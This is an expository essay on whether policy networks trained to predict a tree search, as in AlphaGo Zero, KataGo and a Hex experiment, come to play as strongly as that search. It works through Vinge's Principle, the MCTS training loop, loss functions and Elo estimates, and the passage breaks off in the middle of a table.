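# Networks trained to predict a tree search: does predicting a stronger player mean matching it?

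## Why predicting a stronger player seems to require matching it

Programs that play board games such as Go and chess usually choose a move by tree search. They explore possible continuations, estimate how each would turn out, and play the move with the best prospects. Since the mid-2010s, many of the best-known programs have paired the search with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of numbers that a computer adjusts using examples. One common type, the policy network, gives each legal move in a position a probability. It is trained on many positions to predict which move a stronger player chose. That player may be a human expert or a slow tree search. For example, the network in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, learned to predict the program's own search.

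A network that has learned to predict a stronger player's moves turns out to be a strong player itself, although the prediction task makes no reference to winning. This holds even with the search switched off, when the network plays whichever move it rates most probable. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, described the effect in *Eric Jang*, a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. By Jang's account, a network of ten or so layers and perhaps three million parameters, trained on expert games, will most likely beat most human players this way. A Go player has up to 361 points to choose from and a game can run to 300 moves, so the tree of possible games has something like 361 to the power of 300 branches. Jang finds it "very mysterious" that so small a network can amortise a search that deep, meaning that the computation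 happens once, in training, and each later decision takes little computation.

An argument from a different literature, about whether people can predict what more intelligent beings will do, makes the effect look either inevitable or impossible, depending on where one starts.

### Vinge's Principle

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to sell a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", as Vinge recalls in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, generalized the difficulty. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent agents in domains too complicated for perfect play.

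The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as it did by making those moves. So people who write a superhuman chess program cannot predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

The principle needs both qualifiers. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn to play perfectly and can then predict a perfect opponent's moves, except when several squares are equally good. Extra intelligence would not help that opponent, so Arbital's contributors allow that the principle may break down in very simple, closed domains. The words "without machine aid" are needed because Deep Blue's programmers could always have started a second copy of the program, shown it the position and read off its move. Without that qualifier, the principle would be false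 of every program that someone can run twice.

The principle concerns exact moves, and much else about a stronger player can still be predicted. A spectator who grows more confident of Deep Blue's strength becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Yudkowsky himself was interested in agents that build other agents or rewrite their own code. If the principle holds, such an agent has to approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

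### The copying argument

The reasoning in the Deep Blue example is short, and it rests on four premises that its usual statement leaves tacit:

- The prediction is exact.
- It holds in every position that the predictor's own game reaches.
- It arrives within the time allowed for a move.
- The predictor is free to act on it.

Suppose all four assumptions hold and a predictor always plays the move the stronger player would make. Its first move leads to the same position as the stronger player's would. The opponent responds only to the position, so it replies as it would have replied to the stronger player, and the next position is the same as well. This repeats until the game ends, so the predictor's game is identical, move for move, to the one the stronger player would have played.

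If the stronger player chooses some moves at random, the predictor can't know those moves in advance, but it can copy the stronger player's probabilities. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of all its moves. So if the predictor gives each move the same probability as the stronger player does, each possible game is as likely with the predictor playing as with the stronger player. Whether or not the stronger player randomizes, the predictor therefore gets the same average score against any opponent. It can do better if it also spots an improvement and plays that instead, which is why the claim is "at least as well".

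Vinge's Principle is the contrapositive of this argument. If the predictor scores worse than the stronger player despite having enough time and freedom to act, then some of its predictions were wrong.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions. The person would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. This last step holds if being smart means deciding equally well under the same conditions, and the premises about time and action supply those conditions. Each of the four premises is worth testing separately.

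In a comment on Arbital's entry, a reader objected that Deep Blue is a list of instructions, so anyone could work out its exact moves with pencil and paper. The reader concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and so thinks the principle applies to Deep Blue, if at all, only when there is a time limit.

The objection seems right, but the copying argument still holds. A person with Deep Blue's program, enough paper and unlimited time could predict Deep Blue's moves by running the program by hand. That person could also play exactly as well as Deep Blue, though a game would take generations. The objection does show that the person's own understanding of chess doesn't limit what they can predict. Someone who can execute a procedure without understanding it is limited by the number of steps available. So anyone who claims that one agent cannot predict another has to specify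 how much computation the predictor can use, how long it has, and which tools it has.

Alan Turing tried this with a chess program. In 1948 he and his friend David Champernowne wrote the rules for a program that no existing machine could run, and Turing later played games with it by doing the arithmetic himself, looking three half-moves ahead. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) gives his pace as more than half an hour a move, though a later passage says fifteen to twenty minutes. In the recorded game, the program lost to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie in 29 moves. A modern computer needs less than five milliseconds for each of those moves, so even at fifteen minutes a move, Turing was about 180,000 times slower.

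Turing also failed to follow his own rules exactly. When the company ChessBase programmed them in 2004, the result differed from his recorded moves in ten places, beginning with the first. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote an independent version and found most of the same discrepancies. Turing's rules award a pawn 0.2 points for each rank it advances, and subtract the square root of the number of squares that a queen could reach from the king's place. Turing opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, which gains 0.4 and loses about 1.4. Moving it one square gains 0.2 and loses 1, which is better by 0.2. Mathias Feist, who programmed the ChessBase version, thinks that Turing never calculated the alternative because, as a chess player, he knew it was illogical. Champernowne admitted that the two of them had probably been "a bit slapdash".

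The episode shows how demanding exact prediction is. The man who wrote the rules had them in front of him and still failed to predict their first output, because he substituted his own judgement of the position for the calculation. The paper machine was a poor player, so the episode doesn't test whether a weak player can predict a strong one. In a real game, one such mistake is enough to end the guarantee that the copier matches the stronger player. The copier is then in a position that the stronger player would have avoided, and has to predict what that player would do there.

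The argument assumes that the copier can predict the stronger player's move in every position that comes up in the copier's own games, and the opponent's moves help determine those positions. Someone who has memorised a thousand of Deep Blue's games can reproduce its moves only until an opponent plays something outside the collection, which may happen on move six. Predicting Deep Blue's replies as Black also doesn't help a copier who is playing White. A perfect record on one collection of games therefore doesn't satisfy the assumption.

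The British illusionist Derren Brown, who considered himself a very poor chess player, once played nine British chess experts at the same time, four of them grandmasters. He won four games, two of them against grandmasters, lost three and drew two. According to ChessBase's *The magical chess experiment*, he paired the players off in his head and relayed each one's moves to the other, so that they were unknowingly playing each other. The score fits this explanation, because each pair could only give Brown one win and one loss, or two draws. The eight paired games therefore came out level, and his extra win must have come from the ninth opponent.

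Brown had the exact move in time for every position in those eight games, and he could play it, so he got expert results without any expert knowledge, just as the argument implies. The argument's conclusion is about results, and concluding that a successful predictor *understands* the game requires something more. The networks do have something more, because Brown could rely on grandmasters in the room, while a policy network playing with its search switched off has no teacher to consult, so whatever picks out the good moves has to be in the network.

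### When the prediction is only approximate

No policy network meets the first premise. Each learns from a teacher, which may be a search, an engine or a person, and predicts some of the teacher's moves but misses others. The copying argument therefore doesn't apply to these networks. Yampolskiy himself grants that predictions better than chance remain possible.

The argument does not run in the other direction either, because two players can be equally strong without choosing the same moves. Chess tablebases are databases that hold the result under perfect play of every position with seven pieces or fewer. A player writing on the blog of Lichess, a chess website, notes that in a drawn position, all the moves that keep the draw are mathematically equally strong. Two perfect players could therefore choose different moves whenever several keep the draw, and neither would lose half a point.

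Match rate and strength are different quantities. The match rate is the share of positions in which the predictor's first choice is the move the predicted player made. Strength is measured by game results, and chess and Go players commonly express it as an Elo rating. A player rated *d* points higher than an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 200 rating points means scoring about 75%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. Only differences in rating have meaning, and only among players who have met each other or shared opponents, so a 2500 rating from a pool of programs is not equivalent to a 2500 rating from a pool of humans.

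A stronger chess program can be worse at predicting human moves. Maia is a network that American researchers built to predict amateur players. Its first choice matched the human's move about 52% of the time, according to Yosha Chess' *Oracle*, a hobbyist's page about a rival program. For the same moves, the first choice of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched only 39% of the time because Stockfish plays so much better than amateurs.

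In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considered how he would predict a stronger chess player. If asked to guess Kasparov's next move, he could only name the best move he could find, and he would give the same answer for a weaker grandmaster. A weak predictor's guess about a strong player is therefore the move the predictor would play. This suggests that, at least when the player is stronger than the predictor, getting better at prediction and getting better at the game are much the same thing.

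Assigning probabilities to a stronger player's moves is not enough to match its play. Arbital describes a hypothetical program, RandomBlue, that draws each move at random from the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet the observer rightly expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, its search probably found something the observer missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is a random draw of a move the observer had good reason to think bad. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless for choosing moves. For example, an observer who gives each of 20 legal moves 5% is calibrated by construction but has no basis for preferring one move to another. A predictor's playing strength depends on how bad its moves are when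 they differ from the stronger player's.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for that in tasks that go on indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less. The version for a game of limited length is simpler, and Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, leaves it as an exercise.

Fix an opponent, and count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For any position *s* in which the network is to move, let *V*(*s*) be the average score if the teacher took over at that point and played the game out. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the average score if the move *a* is made first and the teacher takes over afterwards. The difference, *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), is what the move gains or loses by the teacher's standard. If the network's game takes it through positions *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, where it makes the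 moves *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, then:

network's score − teacher's score = average of [ *A*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *A*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … + *A*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ) ]

The average is over the games that the network itself plays. The formula holds because the value *V* starts each game at the teacher's average score and ends at the actual result, so its changes along the way add up to the difference. Each of the network's moves changes *V* by *A*. The opponent's replies also change *V*, but those changes average out to zero because *Q* already averages over the replies.

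If the network copies perfectly, every term is zero on average and the scores are equal, so the copying argument drops out as a special case. Otherwise only the departures matter, each one weighted by its cost. The positions that count are the ones the network reaches, which need not resemble the ones in the teacher's games. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch", and it is the reason a high match rate on the teacher's games guarantees less than it appears to. A term can also be positive. The teacher is not perfect, and a departure that improves on the teacher's choice raises the network above it. (*V* here is the result the teacher would really get on average. It is not the number that the teacher's own evaluation would display, which may be mistaken.)

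Suppose a player faces an opponent exactly as strong as the teacher, against whom the teacher would score 50%. The player agrees with the teacher on 95% of moves and makes a game-losing blunder on the rest. If the blunders fall at random, its chance of getting through 40 moves without one is 0.95^40, or about 13%. It scores 50% in those games and loses the others, so its overall score is about 6%, which puts it some 460 Elo points below the teacher. Even with 99% agreement and the same kind of blunder, it would be about 120 points weaker.

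The other player agrees with the teacher on only half its moves but loses nothing when it differs, so every term in the sum is zero and it is exactly as strong as the teacher. A more realistic version might lose half a percentage point of expected score each time it differs. In a 40-move game, its 20 differing moves would lower its expected score by ten points to 40%, which puts it about 70 Elo points below the teacher. By match rate alone, the blunderer, at 95%, would look like a much better copy.

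The success of a policy network can be read in two ways, so it does not by itself settle how prediction and strength are related. The first reading is that the networks support Vinge's Principle. A network starts out bad at both playing and predicting, training improves both at once, and by the time it predicts a strong player well, it is no longer the less intelligent of the two. Where it still mispredicts in ways that hurt its play, it is still weaker. On this view, Jang's mystery is what anyone who accepted the copying argument should have expected.

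The networks also show that a planner's skill can pass to a system that does not plan and needs little computation. The teacher works through thousands of continuations for each move, and the network tends to choose the same move after evaluating the position once. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an essay on the program's design, describes training the policy network as a way to bypass the compute-heavy search and pick good moves directly. Jang goes further and says that over time the network takes over all the work of the hardware that once ran the search, although he adds that a search on top will always make it stronger.

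Both claims could be true, since the copying argument leaves out how much computation it takes to become a good predictor. They differ on how large a gap remains between a network and its teacher when the network plays alone, and on how much computation it took to shrink the gap to that size.

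## AlphaGo Zero: a network trained to predict its own search

AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict a stronger player, which is the same network with a tree search added. DeepMind's earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play, given only the rules of Go (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Any strength its network has without the search therefore came from learning to predict the search's moves and the winners of the program's games against itself.

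### The training loop

The network receives the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour to move, and it has two outputs. The policy is a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The value estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had a separate network for each output.

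Monte Carlo tree search builds up a tree of continuations one simulation at a time. (The name comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it. AlphaGo Zero asks its network instead.) For each move in its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and goes down the tree. At every position *s* on the way, it follows the move *a* with the highest total of

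*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. It is a running estimate, whereas the *Q* in Kakade and Langford's formula was an exact average score. *P* is the probability that the network's policy gave the move, often called its prior. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts the earlier visits to the move, *N*(*s*) is the sum of those counts over all moves, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. It shrinks as a move's visit count grows, so the average evaluation counts for more as the search goes on.

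When a simulation reaches a position that is not in the tree yet, the program runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies the priors for the new position's moves. The program passes the value output back up the path, switching its sign at each step because the players alternate. It adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the new evaluation in that move's average.

After the last simulation, AlphaGo Zero chooses its move by visit count, because a high average from a few visits is less reliable than a thousand visits to a move that kept looking good as the search examined it further. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks at random in proportion to the counts, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also stores each position with the visit proportions, written π, and at the end of the game adds the result *z*,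 which is 1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.

Those records are the training data. For each stored position, the training program adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*) + *k*‖θ‖²

where *v* is the network's value, *p*(*a*) is its probability for the move *a*, and the sum runs over all moves. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The middle term, the cross-entropy, penalises low probabilities on moves that the search visited often. The last one, with a small constant *k*, discourages large parameters, which helps to keep the network from fitting accidents in the data. Nothing in the loss rewards the network for winning. Winning comes in only through the forecast of *z* and through a search that favours moves with high evaluations.

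AlphaGo Zero's developers then put each updated network back into the search and had it play 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55% of them, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, it replaced that version and generated the next 25,000 training games. Meanwhile, training continued on positions from the most recent 500,000 games.

According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the later chess program Leela Chess Zero is trained the same way. Its policy is trained with a cross-entropy loss to match the search's visit proportions, and its value is trained on game results.

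### One position, worked through

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search runs 1,600 simulations with *c* = 1. The evaluations below are invented, but the visit counts are calculated from them with the formula.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average evaluation | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
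| Visits | 320 | 1,120 | 160 |
| Bonus | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Evaluation plus bonus | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Visit proportion (the target) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The totals in the fifth row are equal because each simulation goes to the move with the highest total, which lowers that move's bonus until another move has a higher total. B has overtaken A in visits because its average evaluation is 0.064 higher, which on a scale from −1 to 1 is about three percentage points of winning chance. Given enough simulations, that small difference outweighs the network's two-to-one preference for A. With the same averages and only 100 simulations, A would have about 45 visits and B about 44. After 160,000 simulations, B would have about 96% of the visits.

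The cross-entropy between the target and the network's probabilities is

−(0.2 ln 0.6 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.175

The cross-entropy is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. No network could bring it to zero, because the target is spread over three moves. Even a network that predicted the visit proportions perfectly would have a cross-entropy of 0.802, the entropy of the target. The remaining 0.373 nats come from the network's prediction error. This excess is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

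Training reduces the loss by changing the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. The loss pulls each move's score in proportion to its target probability minus its current one: −0.4 for A, +0.4 for B and 0 for C. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the probabilities would become about 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, and the gap would fall from 0.373 to about 0.12. The network would then choose B without any search. In practice a single training step is much smaller. It also changes parameters that the network uses in every other position, so a correction in one position can carry over to positions that no search has examined.

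In this way, the network gets the benefit of looking ahead without having to search. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a one-player example small enough to check by hand. Going left from the start ends the game with 1 point. Going right leads to a second choice, where left loses 3 points and right earns 2. A player who expects to choose at random at the second step would value going right at −0.5 and would therefore go left. Starting from the same equal probabilities, a search of 1,003 simulations finds that right is the better second move, values going right at the start at about 1.98, and gives that first move a probability of 98.4%. A network trained on that target would go right without evaluating the second position.

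### A target that moves with the predictor

In this loop, the network learns to predict a player that consists of the same network plus extra computation. A training search evaluates up to 1,600 positions, and the policy has to predict the search's result after evaluating only one. According to the copying argument, a network that predicted the search perfectly would play as well as the search. But the search uses the network's own probabilities and evaluations, so improving the network also strengthens the player it has to predict.

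Suppose that training succeeds completely in the worked position, so that the network now gives A, B and C exactly the 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 of the last search. If the evaluations stay the same, a new 1,600-simulation search starting from those probabilities ends at about 0.06, 0.87 and 0.07, and the gap between network and search grows from zero to 0.09 nats. After another round of perfect training, the search would end at about 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05, with a gap of 0.03 nats. In a real run the evaluations also change as the value output improves, and a search that had settled on B may find a refutation.

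Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the search does to the network's probabilities at each round. They proved that the visit proportions track the solution of an optimisation problem: among all ways of spreading probability over the moves, choose the one that maximises the average evaluation, minus a penalty for departing from the network's policy. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ shrinks roughly as *c*/√*N*, where *N* is the number of simulations. The solution is

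π(*a*) = λ · *P*(*a*) / (α − *Q*(*a*))

with the constant α set so that the probabilities add up to one. Put in the numbers from the table, with λ = 0.025 and α = 0.111, and the formula returns 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Frankston and Howard point out that this solution is in essence the one that makes the evaluation plus bonus equal for all moves, as in the table.

So each round moves the network's policy towards better-evaluated moves, and more search lets it move further. With few simulations, the target stays close to what the network already plays. With many, it depends almost entirely on the evaluations. Visit counts are a convenient training target but not an essential one. When Grill and colleagues trained on the exact solution instead, a program playing the video game Ms Pacman learned much better with 5 simulations per move, though with 50 the change of target made no noticeable difference.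 Frankston and Howard used the exact solution throughout a faster kind of search. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, it produced networks as good as the usual search did, in about a third of the training time.

The same arithmetic implies that a position trains the policy only to the extent that the search's visit proportions differ from the network's probabilities. Where they are equal, the pull on every score is zero. KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu created and volunteers help to train, therefore gives more weight to positions where they differ more. According to the project's notes on its methods, KataGo spreads half of the training weight in each game evenly over the fully searched positions and divides the other half in proportion to the divergence between the network's policy and the search's. The worked position has a divergence of 0.373. In a game where the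 average divergence is 0.1, its weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.73, or about 2.37, so KataGo writes it into the training data twice and adds a third copy with probability 0.37. A position that the network predicted perfectly has weight 0.5 and appears half the time. Wu counts the method among the larger improvements in KataGo's training.

Oversampling surprising positions also makes KataGo's network a biased predictor of its search, because training doesn't reduce those positions' weight afterwards to compensate, as a statistician normally would. The bias is deliberate and meant to improve play. According to the notes, the policy's purpose is to suggest moves for the search to explore, so giving rare good moves slightly too much probability seems harmless.

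### If the network predicted its search exactly

Suppose the loop reached its end point, and the network gave every move in every position exactly the probability that the search would give it. Using the search would then change nothing, at least for a search of the size used in training. By the formula from Grill and colleagues, if π(*a*) equals *P*(*a*), then α − *Q*(*a*) must equal λ for every move with nonzero probability, so all of those moves must have the same average evaluation.

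The end point is perfect play if two further conditions hold. The evaluations must be accurate, meaning that each equals the average result if the network went on to play both sides. The search must also have explored enough that no move the network never plays has a higher evaluation than the moves it does play. In positions where the next move ends the game, accurate evaluations are just the results, so the network plays the best move. One move earlier, the evaluations correctly reflect best play from the next position on, so the moves with the highest evaluation are again the best ones. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the empty board.

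*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in more general terms. It defines an improvement step as one that makes a policy better somewhere and worse nowhere, unless the policy is already optimal. When evaluations are exact, shifting probability towards better-evaluated moves is guaranteed to be such a step, so the loop can settle only on an optimal policy. With approximate evaluations this guarantee no longer holds, because a shift towards a move that only looks better can make the policy worse. The paper's method therefore shrinks a move's apparent advantage according to how uncertain it is. For example, if the likely error is as large as the typical advantage, the method counts only half of the move's apparent advantage. In experiments that included an AlphaZero-style program on chess and 9×9 Go, the modified step improved performance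 overall.

Real networks have flawed evaluations and real searches are finite, so a network could in principle predict its search perfectly and still play badly. Suppose move B in the worked position loses to a long sequence that 1,600 simulations never reach, so the averages still favour B. The network moves closer to the search each round, and the gap shrinks from 0.373 to 0.09 to 0.03 and on toward zero, until both play B and lose. KataGo's notes describe a version of this problem in the opening. If the search consistently undervalues some tactic, the recent training data fill up with searches that reject the move, and the policy's probability for it falls almost to nothing. Some weaknesses of this kind let much weaker opponents beat top Go programs.

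The search can also miss a good move because the network gives it a tiny probability. In the formula, a move with probability zero stays at zero however good it is, and a finite search can round a very small probability down to zero visits. The notes show three positions in which an older KataGo network gave the correct move probabilities of 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%. When moves look equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so a move at 0.008% would be due about an eighth of a visit in 1,600 simulations. It would probably get none, and the training target would then repeat the network's mistake.

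To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each training search, with a weight of 25%. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced KataGo, uses the same mixture. According to David Wu's notes on KataGo, this is roughly like picking about eleven legal moves at random and adding 2.5 percentage points to each one's prior. In a search of 1,600 simulations, a picked move then gets about 40 visits, which may be enough to expose a good move. Any particular move has only about a 3% chance of being picked, so later versions of KataGo aim half of the noise at moves whose priors are low but still well above those of obviously pointless moves. Wu calls the evidence for this change only suggestive. KataGo also leaves visits that came only from exploration out of the training target, so that the network isn't trained to predict the noise.

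The search can shift the policy even when it finds no difference between the moves. Suppose three moves have identical evaluations and priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search runs 27 simulations. The bonuses balance when the visits are 17, 8 and 2, or 63%, 30% and 7%. The "1 +" in the formula has raised the share of the most likely move and lowered that of the least likely. Over many rounds, this drift could eliminate moves that are just as good. KataGo counteracts it by flattening the priors slightly before each training search, so that a strong preference for a move lasts only if the search supports it.

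The stored positions come from games that the network played with search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that chess networks playing without search are weaker and reach a different mix of positions. Kakade and Langford described this mismatch.

### The ratings with and without search

How close did AlphaGo Zero come to the end point? The full version trained for 40 days, during which it played 29 million games against itself. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament at five seconds a move and included a player that simply made the network's most probable move. (TPUs are Google's chips for running neural networks.)

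| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | one evaluation per move | 3,055 |

The bottom two rows are the best evidence that a network can absorb a planner's skill and use it with little computation. AlphaGo Fan searched with 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion. Two years later, a better network choosing each move with a single evaluation came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, so it should score about 37% against it. The network was trained without human examples. It was worse at predicting professionals' moves than a network trained on human games, but it made a much stronger program.

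The top and bottom rows favour the other side, since the search still adds 2,130 points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. (The paper prints the formula with *e* where the usual one has 10, which would give one in 206. Its statement that a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning fits only the usual version.)

The 2,130-point gap between the network alone and the full AlphaGo Zero is the sum of four smaller gaps: 89 points from the network to AlphaGo Fan, 595 from Fan to AlphaGo Lee, 1,119 from Lee to AlphaGo Master and 327 from Master to Zero. A gap of 2,130 points predicts that the network would win about one game in 211,000, so a direct match of 1,000 games would almost certainly have ended 1,000–0, which would show only that the gap is large. Similarly, when a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days,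 beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, the result was compatible with any lead above roughly 600 points. The gap between Master and Zero is well supported, because a 327-point lead predicts a score of 87% and Zero beat Master 89–11 in a separate match with longer thinking times. The 1,119-point gap between Lee and Master is harder to check directly, because it predicts only one win for Lee in about 630 games.

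Adding up the rating gaps between versions assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that the margins by which Zero beats Master and Master beats Lee determine the margin between Zero and Lee. This may not hold for programs descended from one another. Silver and colleagues say that AlphaGo's ratings are unrealistically high when based on games between its own versions, and they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. The size of the gap between Zero and Lee is therefore uncertain, though there is no serious doubt that it is many hundreds of points.

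The gap between the network and the search it was trained to predict was smaller than 2,130 points. That search took 0.4 seconds a move, while the tournament player had five, about 12 times as long, or between three and four doublings. According to KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 points. If AlphaGo Zero gained similarly, the 0.4-second search was some 550 to 900 points weaker than the tournament player, and the network was perhaps 1,200 to 1,600 points weaker than that search. This estimate is rough because it uses another program's figure, but the correction is too large to leave out.

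A gap of that size can exist even when the network and the search choose the same move more often than not. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, compared KataGo's first choice without search to its choice after 100,000 visits for every position in four famous or typical games, using four networks of different size and training. The two choices agreed in 53% to 64% of positions. In the three games between strong players, agreement tended to rise with the strength of the network. In a 2019 title game, for example, it was 53% for the weakest network and 61% for the strongest. In the fourth game, played by amateurs, the larger networks agreed with the search less often as training went on. Across 915 positions from strong amateur games, the stronger network's policy diverged less from the search on average, as expected if training were converging towards the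 end point, but its worst cases were more extreme.

A Go game can have well over a hundred moves for each player, so even a small average loss on the roughly 40% of moves where the policy and the search differ adds up.

### Go networks without search since 2017

Later Go networks also play at a high level without search. In *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021), Tristan Cazenave reports that a network instantly playing its policy's first choice on KGS, an internet Go server, reached a strong 6 dan, a high amateur grade, and its rating was still rising. His previous best for a policy network alone was 5 dan.

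The most careful estimate of a top program's strength without search seems to be in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2022), which puts a 2022 KataGo network at the level of a weak professional. One of its two pieces of evidence is that, on KGS, searchless bots running a slightly older network ranked among the top 100 or so European players. That comparison is loose, because people play less seriously online, some cheat with programs, and anyone can play a fixed bot repeatedly until they find what beats it.

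The second estimate relies on other programs. ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook's researchers, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals while searching 80,000 positions a move. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best living player at least 90% of the time, which puts it at 4,245 or more on goratings.org, a site that rates professionals. A later version was about 150 points stronger, and an early KataGo network was about level with that version, so they rated the KataGo network at 4,395 with the same amount of search. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the early one searching 1,600 positions a move, which puts it about 823 points lower. Increasing the early network's search from 1,600 to 80,000 positions adds about 834 points. Subtracting both differences from 4,395 gives the 2022 network a rating of about 2,738 without search.

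The final estimate depends heavily on the first assumption. Twenty wins out of twenty are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, which would lower the estimate by about 120 points. The chain also assumes that rating differences add up, as AlphaGo Zero's ladder does. The direct measurement in the middle of the chain, 27 wins in 3,200 games, does not depend on this assumption, and neither does the broad conclusion that the network alone is strong by human standards but far weaker than a modest search.

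Wang and colleagues also estimated how much search strengthened the network. Adding 8 simulations a move raised its rating by about 325 points, enough to place it among the world's top 500 players. Beyond 128 simulations, it was superhuman. With 512, it was about 1,762 points stronger than without search and more than 600 points above the top-rated human. KataGo's training searches at the time used up to 1,500 simulations. On the same trend, the network alone was about 2,000 points weaker than the search it was trained to predict, after learning from more than 56 million games.

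KataGo's training run had passed 106 million games by late 2026, and in August it began to switch to transformers, the type of network that language models use. The KataGo site rates each new network in games with several hundred simulations a move, so it is unclear how well the newest ones play without search. They are probably stronger than the 2022 network. But if the site's figure of 150 to 250 points for each doubling of speed still holds, the search still finds much that the network's first choice misses.

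## Hex: a network that equalled the search it imitated

In AlphaGo Zero, each improvement to the network also strengthened the search it had to predict, so the network never had a fixed player to match. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) reports a cleaner comparison in the board game Hex. Its network learned to imitate a tree search that contained no network and stayed the same throughout, and the two could then play each other.

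In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. Draws are impossible, and the first player can always force a win from an empty board. The experiment used a 9×9 board, so a game lasts at most 81 moves.

The teacher was an older kind of Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates new positions by playing random games from them. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and played the move it had explored most. It also used a shortcut called RAVE, which counts the result of a simulated game towards taking a cell immediately even if the player took it later in that game, because a cell worth having later is often worth having now. The network has 13 convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring cells, and runs once per position.

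### Predicting the chosen move or the visit counts

The training set held 100,000 positions, each from a different game, so that the examples would be independent. The games came from a faster search of 1,000 simulations a move, and the full search then analysed each position. Anthony and colleagues trained two networks on the results. One learned only which move *a*\* the search chose, with the loss

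−ln *p*(*a*\*)

The other learned the search's visit proportions, π, with the cross-entropy loss from AlphaGo Zero's training:

−Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

The two losses penalize mistakes differently. Suppose the search visits move A 5,100 times, B 4,700 times and C 200 times, and therefore plays A. The table compares a network that splits its probability between A and B with one that splits it between A and C. The last column excludes the loss that no network could avoid.

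| | A | B | C | Chosen-move loss | Visit-count loss |
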